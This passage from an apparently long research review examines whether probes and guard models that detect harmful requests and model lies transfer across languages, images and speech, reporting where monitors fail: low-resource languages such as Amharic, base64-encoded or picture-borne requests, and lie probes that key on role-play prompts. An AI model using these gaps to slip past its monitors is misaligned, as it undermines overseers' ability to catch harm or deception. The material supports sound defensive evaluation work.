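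For a harder comparison, Balani and Panda used *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set written to find models that refuse too much. It has 250 safe English questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process. Small edits turn these into 200 unsafe questions, such as how to kill a person.

Balani and Panda trained one probe on English AdvBench and Alpaca prompts and another on English XSTest prompts. Each probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the prompt's last token. They tested both probes, unchanged, on machine translations into nine languages. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B and for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model.

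| Language | Resource level | Qwen, unrelated harmless prompts | Qwen, look-alikes | Aya, unrelated harmless prompts | Aya, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | medium | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
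| Arabic | medium | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | medium | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

When the harmless prompts are unrelated to the harmful ones, the probes rank Amharic and Swahili prompts nearly as well as French ones, much as Aziz and colleagues found. When the harmless prompts closely resemble the harmful ones, the score for French barely changes, the scores for Swahili and Telugu drop by about 0.2, and the score for Amharic falls almost to chance.

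Aziz and colleagues also tested their classifiers on other harmful prompts, including native speakers' translations and locally written Indonesian ones. The best Gemma classifier averaged at least 90% on each collection. But they again used Alpaca-type harmless prompts, so the good results don't answer the objection.

### Other explanations for the drop

Prompt length doesn't explain the drop. A classifier that counts tokens has an AUROC of 0.534 on XSTest, little better than guessing, so the probes can't have relied on length for their high scores in English and French.

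Poor translation is a more serious possibility. Balani and Panda translated each XSTest prompt back into English and measured its overlap with the original using chrF, which compares short sequences of letters and gives a score from 0 to 100. Amharic scored lowest, at 55.5. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all scored about 68, yet Qwen's AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu but only 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Across all nine languages, lower-resource languages still tended to have larger drops after controlling for chrF, with a partial correlation of about 0.7 in both models.

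This control probably misses the translation errors that matter most for XSTest, where a single word can separate a safe prompt from an unsafe one. If the translator takes "Python" for a snake, the harmless question becomes one about killing an animal. Translating it back gives "Python" again, so chrF does not detect the error. Figures of speech such as "kill time" cause similar problems. An AdvBench instruction usually stays harmful even if the translator gets a word wrong, so translation errors would lower scores on look-alikes more than on unrelated prompts. A Telugu speaker would have to check whether each translated prompt still has the right label.

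Tokenisation may also contribute. Qwen's tokenizer uses about one token per English word for Mandarin, five for Amharic and eight for Telugu. AUROC tended to fall more in languages that needed more tokens. When Balani and Panda controlled for both token count and chrF, the partial correlation with resource level in Qwen fell from 0.70 to 0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. Hindi is an exception. It needs as many tokens as Amharic in Qwen, but its AUROC fell by only 0.069. Nine languages are too few to separate three causes that tend to occur together.

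These controls don't cover other differences between the two conditions. The harmful prompts change along with the harmless ones, from AdvBench instructions to XSTest questions. The layer also changes, because Balani and Panda used the one that worked best in English for each prompt set. In Qwen, this was layer 13 for the unrelated prompts and layer 23 of 28 for the look-alikes. Features near the end of a model tend to be more language-specific, as in the experiments on Claude, so part of the drop could come from using a later layer. Testing both prompt sets at both layers would show how much of the drop is due to the layer.

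The results probably also look better than they should because the test prompts are translations of the prompts used to train the English probe. With 450 training prompts and 3,584 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels. It could score a French prompt correctly because the prompt's activation resembles that of the English original, even if the probe has learned little about harm in general. The probes did rank unseen English prompts well, so they hadn't only memorised the training prompts. But they might score even lower on new prompts in Amharic or Swahili than they do in the table.

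Some languages have wide 95% intervals, such as 0.666 to 0.899 for Telugu in Qwen and 0.725 to 0.843 for Swahili. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the choice of prompts but not the choice of languages, and each resource level has only three languages.

Anyone repeating the experiment should also check its labels. Balani and Panda describe the 200 contrast prompts as safe requests written to resemble unsafe ones, but they are unsafe in the original dataset. This is probably a mistake in the description, because the paper elsewhere treats the 200 as harmful and the other 250 as harmless, which matches the original labels. If both groups had been safe, the probes would have been detecting something other than harm.

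### How much the models understand

A probe that fails in Amharic is less worrying if the model can't understand Amharic well enough to help with a harmful request. Aziz and colleagues also gave their models a translated general-knowledge test with four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. Qwen scored 26.2% in Amharic and 26.9% in Swahili. If Qwen can barely follow these languages, we would expect a probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly in them.

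But a model can score low on this test and still understand some of the language. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, yet it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili prompts and 1.0% of harmless ones. The danger is greatest in a language where the model can give useful help but the probe fails. Finding such a language requires testing the model and the probe on the same prompts.

### Look-alikes are already hard in English

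The English scores of 0.997 and 0.998 in the table come from probes trained on look-alikes. A probe trained on the usual easy contrast can do much worse, even when tested in the same language. Schwarz (2026, *The Entanglement Wall*) trained probes for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, then tested them on 70 pairs of English requests. The requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for help causing harm and the other for help with legitimate work, such as analysing malware during an authorised investigation.

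The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on the easy contrast to between 0.701 and 0.860. With thresholds set on easy examples, the probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones; the Llama probe flagged 69 of the 70 harmless requests. With new thresholds chosen on matched pairs, the average error was still 23% to 33%. The same probes raised few false alarms on XSTest, so XSTest may be a fairly mild test.

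Training on matched pairs restored the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it, so a team could largely fix the problem in English by collecting look-alikes for training. But Balani and Panda's probes were trained this way and still failed in Amharic.

Aziz and colleagues are right that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the missing refusals. They make a stronger claim in their paper's title, that these failures are not failures of representation. Supporting it would require evidence that the models can distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones, which their prompts can't provide. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades, but their experiment shows only that a probe trained in English doesn't find it. The models might represent the distinction in Amharic along another direction or at another layer. A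 probe trained on harmful Amharic requests and similar harmless ones could settle this, but neither group reports one.

The uncertainty about the cause changes little for a safety team, because an English-trained probe that can't distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones in Amharic will either miss attacks or flag ordinary users.

### Training on dozens of languages

OMNIGUARD, the detector by Verma and colleagues, is sometimes a better model for what a team would actually build, because it doesn't rely on English alone. The researchers first looked for a layer where translations have similar activations. For N English sentences e and their translations l, they computed what they call the U-Score:

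U = average of sim(h(eᵢ), h(lᵢ)) − average of sim(h(eᵢ), h(lⱼ)) for i ≠ j

Here h is the activation averaged over a sentence's tokens and sim is the cosine similarity. The score is high when sentences resemble their own translations more than they resemble translations of other sentences. In Llama 3.3, the score for the 53 natural languages peaked at layer 57. The score for the 20 ciphers was much lower.

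The U-Score makes the same comparison as Wu and colleagues' test of the semantic hub and has the same weakness. In the earlier example with dogs and bridges, the U-Score would be 0.2 even though the activations group by language rather than meaning. The score also doesn't measure harm. It was still useful for choosing the detector's layer. On four sets of toxic and harmless text, a detector at layer 57 was right 73% of the time on average, compared with 64% at layer 10, 68% at layer 75 and 59% at the last layer. Nearby layers might have worked just as well.

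The researchers translated 2,800 labelled English prompts into the other languages and trained the detector on the versions in 37 of the 73 languages, about 103,000 examples. The detector averaged 86.2% accuracy on natural languages and 73.1% on ciphers. Because its training data covered about half the languages, these averages don't measure how well a detector trained only on English would do.

The 36 languages and ciphers left out of training give a fairer measure of transfer. Accuracy on them was 81.9%, compared with 84.9% across all 73 on the same test sets. Verma and colleagues further trained PolyGuard, a multilingual guard model, on the same 37 languages, and it reached 75.1%. This is good evidence that training on many languages helps with others, though some of the unseen languages may be closely related to the training languages.

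Five of the seven test sets behind these averages appear to contain only harmful prompts, so a detector that flagged everything would have 100% accuracy on them. The other two are probably half toxic and half harmless, because a baseline that almost never raised a flag scored about 50% on them and close to zero on the other five. On these two sets, OMNIGUARD scored 73% and 71% in the unseen languages. If it caught 85% of the toxic texts, an accuracy of 72% would mean that it wrongly flagged about 41% of the harmless ones. The actual balance between missed toxic texts and false alarms could be different. At the same accuracy, a detector with no false alarms would catch only 44% of the toxic texts.

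Verma and colleagues trained a version of their detector on English only and tested it on requests hidden inside Python code. Without any examples of that format, it was right about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Fewer than five examples raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. However, the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from a collection of online comments, so the new examples may have taught the detector to distinguish the two sources.

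Aziz and colleagues repeated the method with training data from only their ten high-resource languages. Adding examples from the target language improved the detector, as it had improved their own simpler classifiers. Those classifiers did about as well as the detector or better, especially on Qwen, so a small neural network on top of the activations seems to offer no special advantage for transfer between languages.

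### Refusal and harm directions in rarer languages

The choice of source language also matters. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They found that models represent refusal in much the same way in all the languages in which they reliably refuse harmful requests. The representation found in any one of these safety-aligned languages carried over to the others. However, harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters in other languages than in English.

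Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that set, so Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The refusal representation transferred from Belarusian, in which the model refused most harmful requests, but not from Bashkir or Tajik, in which it refused very few. It did not transfer even between Bashkir and Tajik. A team would therefore do better to start from languages in which the model already refuses reliably than from whatever rare language the team has data for. But this evidence concerns refusal in one model, and a monitor's harm direction may behave differently.

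*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) raises doubts about low-resource languages more generally. The study tested models with seven to eight billion parameters in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts and wrote localised versions, which express the same harmful intent in terms familiar to local readers.

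In each language, the researchers subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference, r_en, the other language's difference, r, retained:

retained share = (r_en·r) / (r_en·r_en)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful and safe prompts in the other language are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. Nearly all the shares were below 10%, and some were negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%. The localised prompts gave similar results to the literal ones. The directions from the two sets of prompts had cosines of at least 0.95 with each other, partly because both calculations subtract the same safe prompts.

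These results seem to contradict those of Aziz and colleagues. A small retained share would not by itself contradict them, because harmful prompts can still rank above harmless ones across a small gap if the scores vary little. In an English example from Llorente-Saguer, turning the base version of Gemma-3 into an assistant rotated its harm direction by 73°. The old direction still ranked the assistant's prompts with an AUROC of 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a newly computed direction. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the old direction caught only 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 75% for the new one.

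Negative shares are harder to reconcile with Aziz and colleagues' results. For Amharic in Llama, the share was −7%, so harmful prompts on average scored lower than safe ones along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found the opposite for Amharic, also with a Llama model, but they used a different layer, a direction from ten languages instead of one, and blunter prompts. Differences between AdvBench and Alpaca unrelated to harm might have helped their direction rank prompts correctly, but nobody has run the two methods on the same prompts.

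Native speakers who read the models' answers often found endless repetition in Twi and corrupted script in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that heavily fragmented Amharic words may distort their measurements. But Mistral complied with one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. So even when a model's grasp of a language is too weak for it to refuse harmful requests, a safety team can't assume it is unable to help with them.

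### What a valid transfer test needs

A test of English-only transfer has to keep the target language out of every earlier step, including the choice of layer and threshold. The test prompts also can't be translations of the training prompts. If a team uses a few examples in the target language, it should report results with and without them, because Llama needed such examples and Gemma mostly did not.

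The harmless prompts should resemble the harmful ones in the language of the test. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) contributes 8,400 harmless prompts that seem toxic, in seven languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) uses the harmless halves of closely matched pairs in many more languages. One Llama model refused 25% of these harmless prompts in Amharic and 6% in Chinese. Speakers of each language should confirm that translated prompts are still harmless or still harmful. To measure only the effect of the resemblance between harmless and harmful prompts, the team should change the harmless prompts and keep the harmful prompts and the layer the same.

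Researchers should run the same test on simple classifiers that use only length, punctuation or individual words. If one of them does nearly as well as the probe, the score is weak evidence that the probe detects harm. A probe trained on matched examples in the target language shows how well a probe at that layer could do. The model's answers to the same prompts show whether it could have helped an attacker.

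Evaluations need to report results for direct and disguised requests separately. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B refused 41 percentage points more often in Bengali than in English when prompts wrapped a harmful request in a long role-play. The paper attributes such results to models following the role-play less competently in other languages, rather than to safer behaviour. An average over both kinds of prompt could therefore hide a serious weakness to direct requests.

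AUROC alone isn't enough to judge a working monitor. Llorente-Saguer found that ShieldGemma, a nine-billion-parameter guard model, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful English prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A transfer test should report how many harmful prompts the monitor catches and how many harmless ones it flags, both at the threshold set in the source language and after any adjustment to it.

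Measuring low false-alarm rates takes many harmless prompts. If a monitor flags none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the rate Anthropic used when comparing its classifiers, a team would need roughly 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms in each language it wants to cover.

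## Harm detectors across text, images and sound

A translated request has the same meaning as the original, so researchers can directly compare a probe's scores on the two. They can't always do this with pictures, because many harmful pictures have no text version.

### Three ways for an image or recording to be harmful

In the simplest case, a user reads a harmful request aloud or sends a photograph of the written request. The words stay the same and only the modality changes, so a monitor could transcribe the input and treat it as ordinary text.

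*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of an injured body with the question "How to make someone become this?" The photograph isn't a translation of any text. A caption can mention the injury, but it leaves out most of the picture, and two captions can differ in how explicit they are. The property to detect may also change between text and images. Text probes usually learn to recognise requests for harmful help, but a photograph of blood or a gun doesn't request anything by itself.

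A text and a picture that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning* (Zhu, Wen et al., 2025) combines the sentence "I want to fly" with a picture of a person on a rooftop. Together they suggest suicide, but the model has to infer this from both. Until it does, its activations contain no concept of self-harm for a probe to detect.

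An invented example shows why the choice of layer matters here.

| Message | With a picture of chocolate | With a picture of dog worming tablets |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm giving this to my dog" | dangerous | safe |
| "I'm giving this to my little sister" | safe | dangerous |

Suppose a linear probe reads a layer where the model hasn't yet combined the message and the picture. Its score is then one number for the message plus one for the picture. The two dangerous combinations together contain each message and each picture once, and so do the two safe ones, so both pairs have the same total score. No weights can therefore put both dangerous combinations above a threshold and both safe ones below it. To separate them, the probe has to read a later layer, where the two are combined, and the model has to have learned that chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

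### Text safety training and harmful pictures

Developers often attach an image encoder to a language model that already refuses harmful text, and add little safety training on images. Xu, Pang and colleagues tested whether the refusals carry over to images in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They collected 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, blood and pornography, and used another model to write a caption for each. They asked three models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Depending on the category, Qwen-VL-Chat refused between 34% and 89% of the captions but less than 6% of the pictures.

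The proposed explanation is that a picture and its caption did not produce similar enough activations in the layers where refusal begins. These are old models, though, and the categories include alcohol and cigarettes, so a model that describes a photograph of a cigarette hasn't necessarily failed to recognise harm.

Li and colleagues looked for the same gap inside Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. They computed the average cosine similarity between last-token activations for pairs of normal prompts, and for pairs of one normal and one harmful prompt. For text, the two averages began to diverge around layer 9, and the gap peaked near layer 20. Prompts with pictures showed no significant gap in those layers.

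The harmful image prompts paired a harmful picture with harmless text, so this result doesn't show what happens when a user photographs a harmful written request. Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure. Photographs differ in so many ways that averaging could hide a small, consistent difference between harmful and harmless ones that a probe might still find.

Li and colleagues then trained "security tensors", extra inputs that make the model refuse harmful pictures without changing its weights. One version inserts 300 artificial token vectors between the picture and the question. It raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 25% to 82%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose only from 0.25% to 0.5%. It also worked on kinds of harm missing from its training data, such as violations of privacy. The vectors began to affect harmful and harmless inputs differently in roughly the same layers,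 9 to 20, that separated harmful from harmless text.

The model must therefore have had enough information about the pictures to tell many harmful ones from harmless ones. The training data included matched negatives, which paired a similarly worded question with a harmless picture. When the researchers left these out, the model refused 91% of such harmless inputs, apparently because the vectors had made it react to the question's wording.

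### A refusal direction that pictures don't trigger

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied harmless questions that become harmful because of an accompanying picture (*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*). In a pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the harmful content was in the text, but only 53.3% when it was in the picture.

The researchers read 200 of Qwen3-VL-8B's failures. In 37%, the model seemed to miss the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the risky content but missed its safety implications. In one case, the model identified a firearm and then gave general advice on swapping its parts. A probe for weapons might have detected the firearm even if a probe for harmful requests did not.

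They also compared inputs that had the same unsafe picture and intent and differed only in the wording of the question. Explicit and harmless wordings produced activations that were similar along an axis for general meaning but clearly separated along an axis for refusal.

To move the activations along that axis, the researchers took the average activation for harmful text that the model refused and subtracted the average for risky picture-and-text inputs that it answered, so the resulting direction doesn't come from text alone. Adding it to the activations of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B made both models more inclined to refuse the risky inputs. It also made them more inclined to refuse harmless inputs, but this effect was much smaller in some layers, such as layer 16 in Qwen.

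The researchers then trained the direction further to make it more selective. On SIUO, a test set in which the picture and the text each look harmless, unsafe responses fell from 47% to 20% in Qwen and from 69% to 23% in Gemma. The training examples came from other test sets, so SIUO is a fairly good test. The share of Qwen's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so Qwen wasn't just refusing more often.

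These models evidently have a representation that leads to refusal, and their later layers can use it when the input includes a picture, but the picture often fails to trigger it. This is a problem for a monitor that relies on a probe, because the probe's score stays low if a risky picture doesn't move the activation along the probe's direction.

Adding the same vector to every activation, the fix for refusals, doesn't fix a linear probe at that layer either. It shifts all the probe's scores equally, as changing the constant b does, so their order stays the same. The vector helps the model because it affects later layers differently for risky and harmless inputs. A probe on one of those later layers might therefore improve, but the developer would have to add the vector for every request.

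### Classifiers trained on images or speech

Verma and colleagues report that OMNIGUARD averaged 88.31% accuracy in detecting harmful images and 93.09% in detecting harmful audio across several kinds of test.

| Input | Number of test sets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with a question | 6 | 95.4% |
| Request shown as an image, with the text disguised | 5 | 79.8% |
| Speech | 9 | 93.1% |

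The disguises included rotating the text, mirroring it and replacing words. The classifier caught at least 98.8% of the requests in four of the test sets, but only 0.4% of those encoded in base64. A model that can read the letters in an image may still be unable to decode base64.

The researchers trained each classifier on its own modality, so these figures don't measure transfer from text. They trained the image classifier on 3,024 harmful and 517 harmless pairs of pictures and questions, and the audio classifier on English prompts converted to speech. The two classifiers also used layers from different models. The researchers chose these layers by using the U-Score to find where pictures resembled their captions and recordings resembled their transcripts. The results show that a classifier trained on such a layer can detect harm in its own modality, but one trained on text might still fail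 on images or audio.

Like most of OMNIGUARD's translated text test sets, the image test sets appear to contain only harmful inputs, so they can't be used to measure how often it flags harmless images. All its harmless training examples came from one collection of general questions about pictures, so OMNIGUARD could have learned to distinguish that collection from the attacks without learning much about harm. This might explain why it caught at least 89% of the inputs in three test sets where the question looks harmless. Xiao and colleagues' models often failed to react to inputs of this kind. Most of the speech tests used the same speech synthesiser as the training data, so the classifier may do worse on real voices.

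### Leaving a modality out of training

Zhu and colleagues tested transfer more directly. Their guard model is also called OmniGuard but is unrelated to Verma and colleagues' detector. They built it by training Qwen2.5-Omni to judge text, images, video and audio and to explain each judgement in writing. For each modality, they trained a version on the other three and tested it on the one they had left out. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

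| Modality tested | Included in training | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out lowered the score by at most 3.4 points. Zhu and colleagues report averages of 81.8 and 79.4, which omit audio. Including audio lowers them to 77.5 and 75.8.

Part of this performance comes from abilities the model already had. Its F1 on the image tests averaged 56.3 before any of this training, so training on other modalities probably accounts for much of the rest. But a video is a series of images, so the version trained without images had still learned from video frames, and the version trained without video had learned from still images.

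One result on speech is more directly relevant to the case where only the modality changes. The guard model was worse at judging spoken versions of written prompts when text was left out of its training, so learning from written requests had helped it with spoken ones. However, training updated all of the model's weights, which gave it far more room to adapt than a linear probe on a fixed model has.

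Yu, Shen and colleagues (*SafeNexus*, 2026) also tested on a modality they had left out, but they measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how well a detector worked. They listed the neurons that contributed strongly to the model's processing of harmful inputs but not of harmless ones, with separate lists for text, text with images, and text with audio. They then kept the neurons that appeared in all three lists.

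Switching these neurons off raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni from 29% to 45%, averaged over several combinations of modalities. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it to only 30%. The model's score on a general test of understanding hardly changed. This result is closer to the counterpart of semantic dementia than the earlier experiments on audio neurons were, although the model lost some of its tendency to respond safely rather than its understanding of a concept.

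Tripling the activity of the shared neurons had the opposite effect. On a separate set of video attacks, the success rate fell from 31% to 14% in Qwen and from 34% to 23% in a second model, VITA-1.5. Yu and colleagues had used no video to find or strengthen the neurons, but they had used images, so this too is a test of transfer from still images to video. Strengthening a neuron can make a model safer even if its activity alone is a poor guide to whether a particular input is harmful.

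### Directions and neurons found with text alone

A safety team with only text examples needs a method that works on pictures without being trained on them. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (*SGM*, 2025) tried this with an existing method that weakens neurons associated with toxic text. They found the neurons using text alone, then weakened them in LLaVA-1.5-7B while it answered 313 harmful prompts that included pictures. For comparison, they repeated the test with neurons found using pictures and text together.

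| Data used to find the neurons | Harmful responses | Responses under 50 tokens | Score on general picture questions, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6% | 161 of 313 | 78.7% |
| Pictures and text | 6% | 3 of 313 | 92.9% |

Without either change, about 45% of the model's responses were harmful. The text-only version prevented harmful responses just as well, but it cut many answers short and damaged the model's other abilities. Some of the short answers may have been harmless only because they contained so little. The text-only version wasn't selective enough, and a monitor with the same weakness would catch harmful pictures but also flag many harmless ones.

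D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found a similar problem with refusal directions. They computed the directions from harmful and harmless text, then used them to strengthen refusal in three models as they described safe and unsafe pictures. In most layers, the models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones. But in layer 10 of Gemma 3, the change made the model refuse 96.4% of the safe pictures.

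This happened because nearly all pictures, safe or unsafe, moved Gemma's activations towards refusal. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that adding a harmless image to a prompt shifted the activations partly along the text-derived refusal direction in all 15 settings. A text probe's score could therefore change just because the input includes a picture.

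D'Incà and colleagues correct for this by averaging the activations for images of random colours and subtracting that average from each picture's activation. Safe and unsafe pictures then look much better separated, as measured by the difference between the two groups' average cosine similarity with the refusal direction.

The correction does less for a linear probe than this suggests, because it too shifts every score equally and leaves the AUROC unchanged. The gap between cosines can still grow, because a cosine also depends on the length of the activation. Suppose an unsafe and a safe picture have components of 5.2 and 5.0 along the refusal direction, and both activations have length 10. Their cosines are 0.52 and 0.50. If the correction subtracts 5.1 from each component and shortens both activations to length 1, the cosines become 0.1 and −0.1. The gap between the cosines has grown from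 0.02 to 0.2, although the difference between the components is still 0.2.

The correction could still be very useful for setting a threshold, as in the earlier example of the shifted language. Without collecting any harmful pictures, a team could estimate how far pictures in general move the scores.

The evidence for speech is more encouraging. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) converted 588 harmful requests to speech and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic. They computed one direction from the recordings and another from the written versions of the same prompts. They removed each direction from layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni while it processed spoken harmful requests, and measured how much less it favoured opening words such as "Sorry" over words such as "Sure".

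On spoken requests, removing the direction derived from text had 99% of the effect of removing the one derived from speech. On written requests, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76, an angle of about 41°. In the earlier example with noisy scores, that angle would lower a probe's AUROC only from 0.998 to about 0.98.

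However, the harmless requests followed fixed templates while the harmful ones did not, so both directions may partly represent phrasing. When the researchers recomputed the speech direction using the more natural safe questions from XSTest, removing it had only about a quarter of the original effect. In addition, every recording used the same synthetic voice, reading the prompts word for word. Foo and Lee note that the model may convert such speech into something like an internal transcript. That would help a monitor trained on text handle clear speech, but accents and background noise could make the transcript less accurate.

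Neither experiment reports how well a text-trained probe detects harmful images or speech at its original threshold, and few published experiments seem to. XSTest would be a convenient place to start because it includes harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Researchers could train a probe on other written prompts, then record people reading the 450 XSTest questions aloud and photograph the questions in print and handwriting. Recording or photographing a safe question wouldn't make it unsafe, as machine translation can. Testing harmful pictures and harmful combinations of text and picture would take more work, because researchers would need to pair each question with a harmful and a harmless picture and have people judge each combination.

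## Deception probes and monitors that read text, across languages

Besides harmful requests from users, overseers want to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, such as lying. The sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could be a lie, a mistake or a line from a story, so a lie detector needs some sign in the activations that the model has the correct answer and is giving a different one. A detector trained in English will work in Russian only if that sign takes the same form in both languages.

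### An English lie probe tested in four other languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports perfect transfer of this kind. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, gave honest and false answers about capital cities in English, Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. For each answer, the probe's inputs were the cosine similarities between the model's activation and its activations for 48 neutral English prompts. After training on English answers alone, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 in each of the other four languages.

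Nyoma got false answers by telling the model to play a fiction game and stay in character, and honest answers by asking short, direct questions. Because the game prompts were longer (about 73 tokens against 43), Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to the same length. The AUROC stayed at 1.000, so prompt length doesn't explain the result.

The game itself might explain the score of 1.000, because every false answer came with a game and no honest answer did. A probe that recognised only games would get the same score. Translation doesn't remove this cue, because even a small model can probably tell in Russian or Chinese that a user has proposed a game. Nyoma gives the same caveat for a related test, in which a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history.

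A steering experiment in the same paper adds to the doubt. Nyoma took the average difference between activations for lies and honest answers and added it to the model's activations while it answered truthfully. None of the eight attempts produced a plausible false answer. Strong steering produced incoherent, story-like text, such as "Harmony" where the right answer was Mercury. A direction that represents fiction might well have this effect, but steering a small model too hard often produces nonsense whatever the direction represents.

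Some evidence also suggests that the probe detects more than the game. Nyoma elicited a second kind of lie by asking the model to bluff the user into believing something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 between families. But these tests didn't vary the language, so nobody knows how an English probe would do on a new kind of lie in Russian. The cross-language tests were also relatively easy, because all four target languages have plenty of training text and capital cities are among the easiest facts for a model to know. A much harder test would use a larger model that lies to achieve a goal, without being asked to, in a language with less training text, such as Amharic.

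### Honest and false answers under the same instructions

The missing control is to put honest and false answers after the same role-play prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 personas who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even if the persona would believe it.

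In the first version of their test, honest answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed the persona prompt. In the second, both followed the persona prompt. In a third test, the answer that obeyed the instruction was false. The prompt called for a sum in square brackets, and the answers offered were the correct number in round brackets and a wrong number in square brackets. The table gives AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B for three earlier probes and a new one that von Klinski and colleagues designed.

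| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience against truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, some after orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first two probes do well when the prompts differ but worse than chance when they match. The third still does well with matched prompts, but it ranks wrong answers that follow instructions above correct answers that disobey them. The new probe does well on every test, partly because its training data broke the link between truth and obedience that the last test targets. Rift's English and Russian results both correspond to the first column, where the prompt alone reveals the answer.

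Truth probes can fail to transfer even without role-play or a change of language. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets and found that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5. The paper calls such pairs nearly orthogonal, though a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60°. Probes transferred only between tasks whose probe directions were similar. If a multilingual test also changes the kind of question, researchers could therefore mistake a failure caused by the new task for one caused by the language.

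Other work on deception doesn't compare languages. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trains separate probes for different types of deception, but it uses only English and lists other languages as an open question. The cross-language evidence is much better for properties related to deception.

### Judging facts in eight languages

Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Fact-Checking*, asked eight models to judge the same 1,500 claims, half of them true, in eight languages. All the models did best in English. The worst result came from Llama-3B in Arabic, where its verdicts ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.523, compared with 0.857 in English. A linear probe on its activations for the Arabic claims reached 0.871, so the model had information about which claims were true that it did not use in its answers.

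The researchers then changed the Arabic activations in up to three layers by subtracting the Arabic average, applying a rotation, and adding the English average. The score for Llama-3B's verdicts on held-out Arabic claims rose to 0.841. Across all models and languages, the method closed an average of 75% of the gap to English. The rotation alone gave 74% of the improvement and replacing the average alone gave 43%, so their effects overlap.

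This closely resembles the earlier invented example of a rotated target language. Ahmad and colleagues seem to have trained a separate probe for each language, so their probe scores don't measure transfer between languages. A safety team could try the same rotation before applying an English probe to Arabic. For facts, the rotation needed only translated pairs and some true-or-false labels to choose the layers. A harm probe would also need translated harmful prompts.

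### Hallucination detectors

A hallucination is a wrong answer that a model presents as fact. It differs from a lie because the model may have no correct answer to hide, but the question of whether detectors transfer across languages applies to both. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

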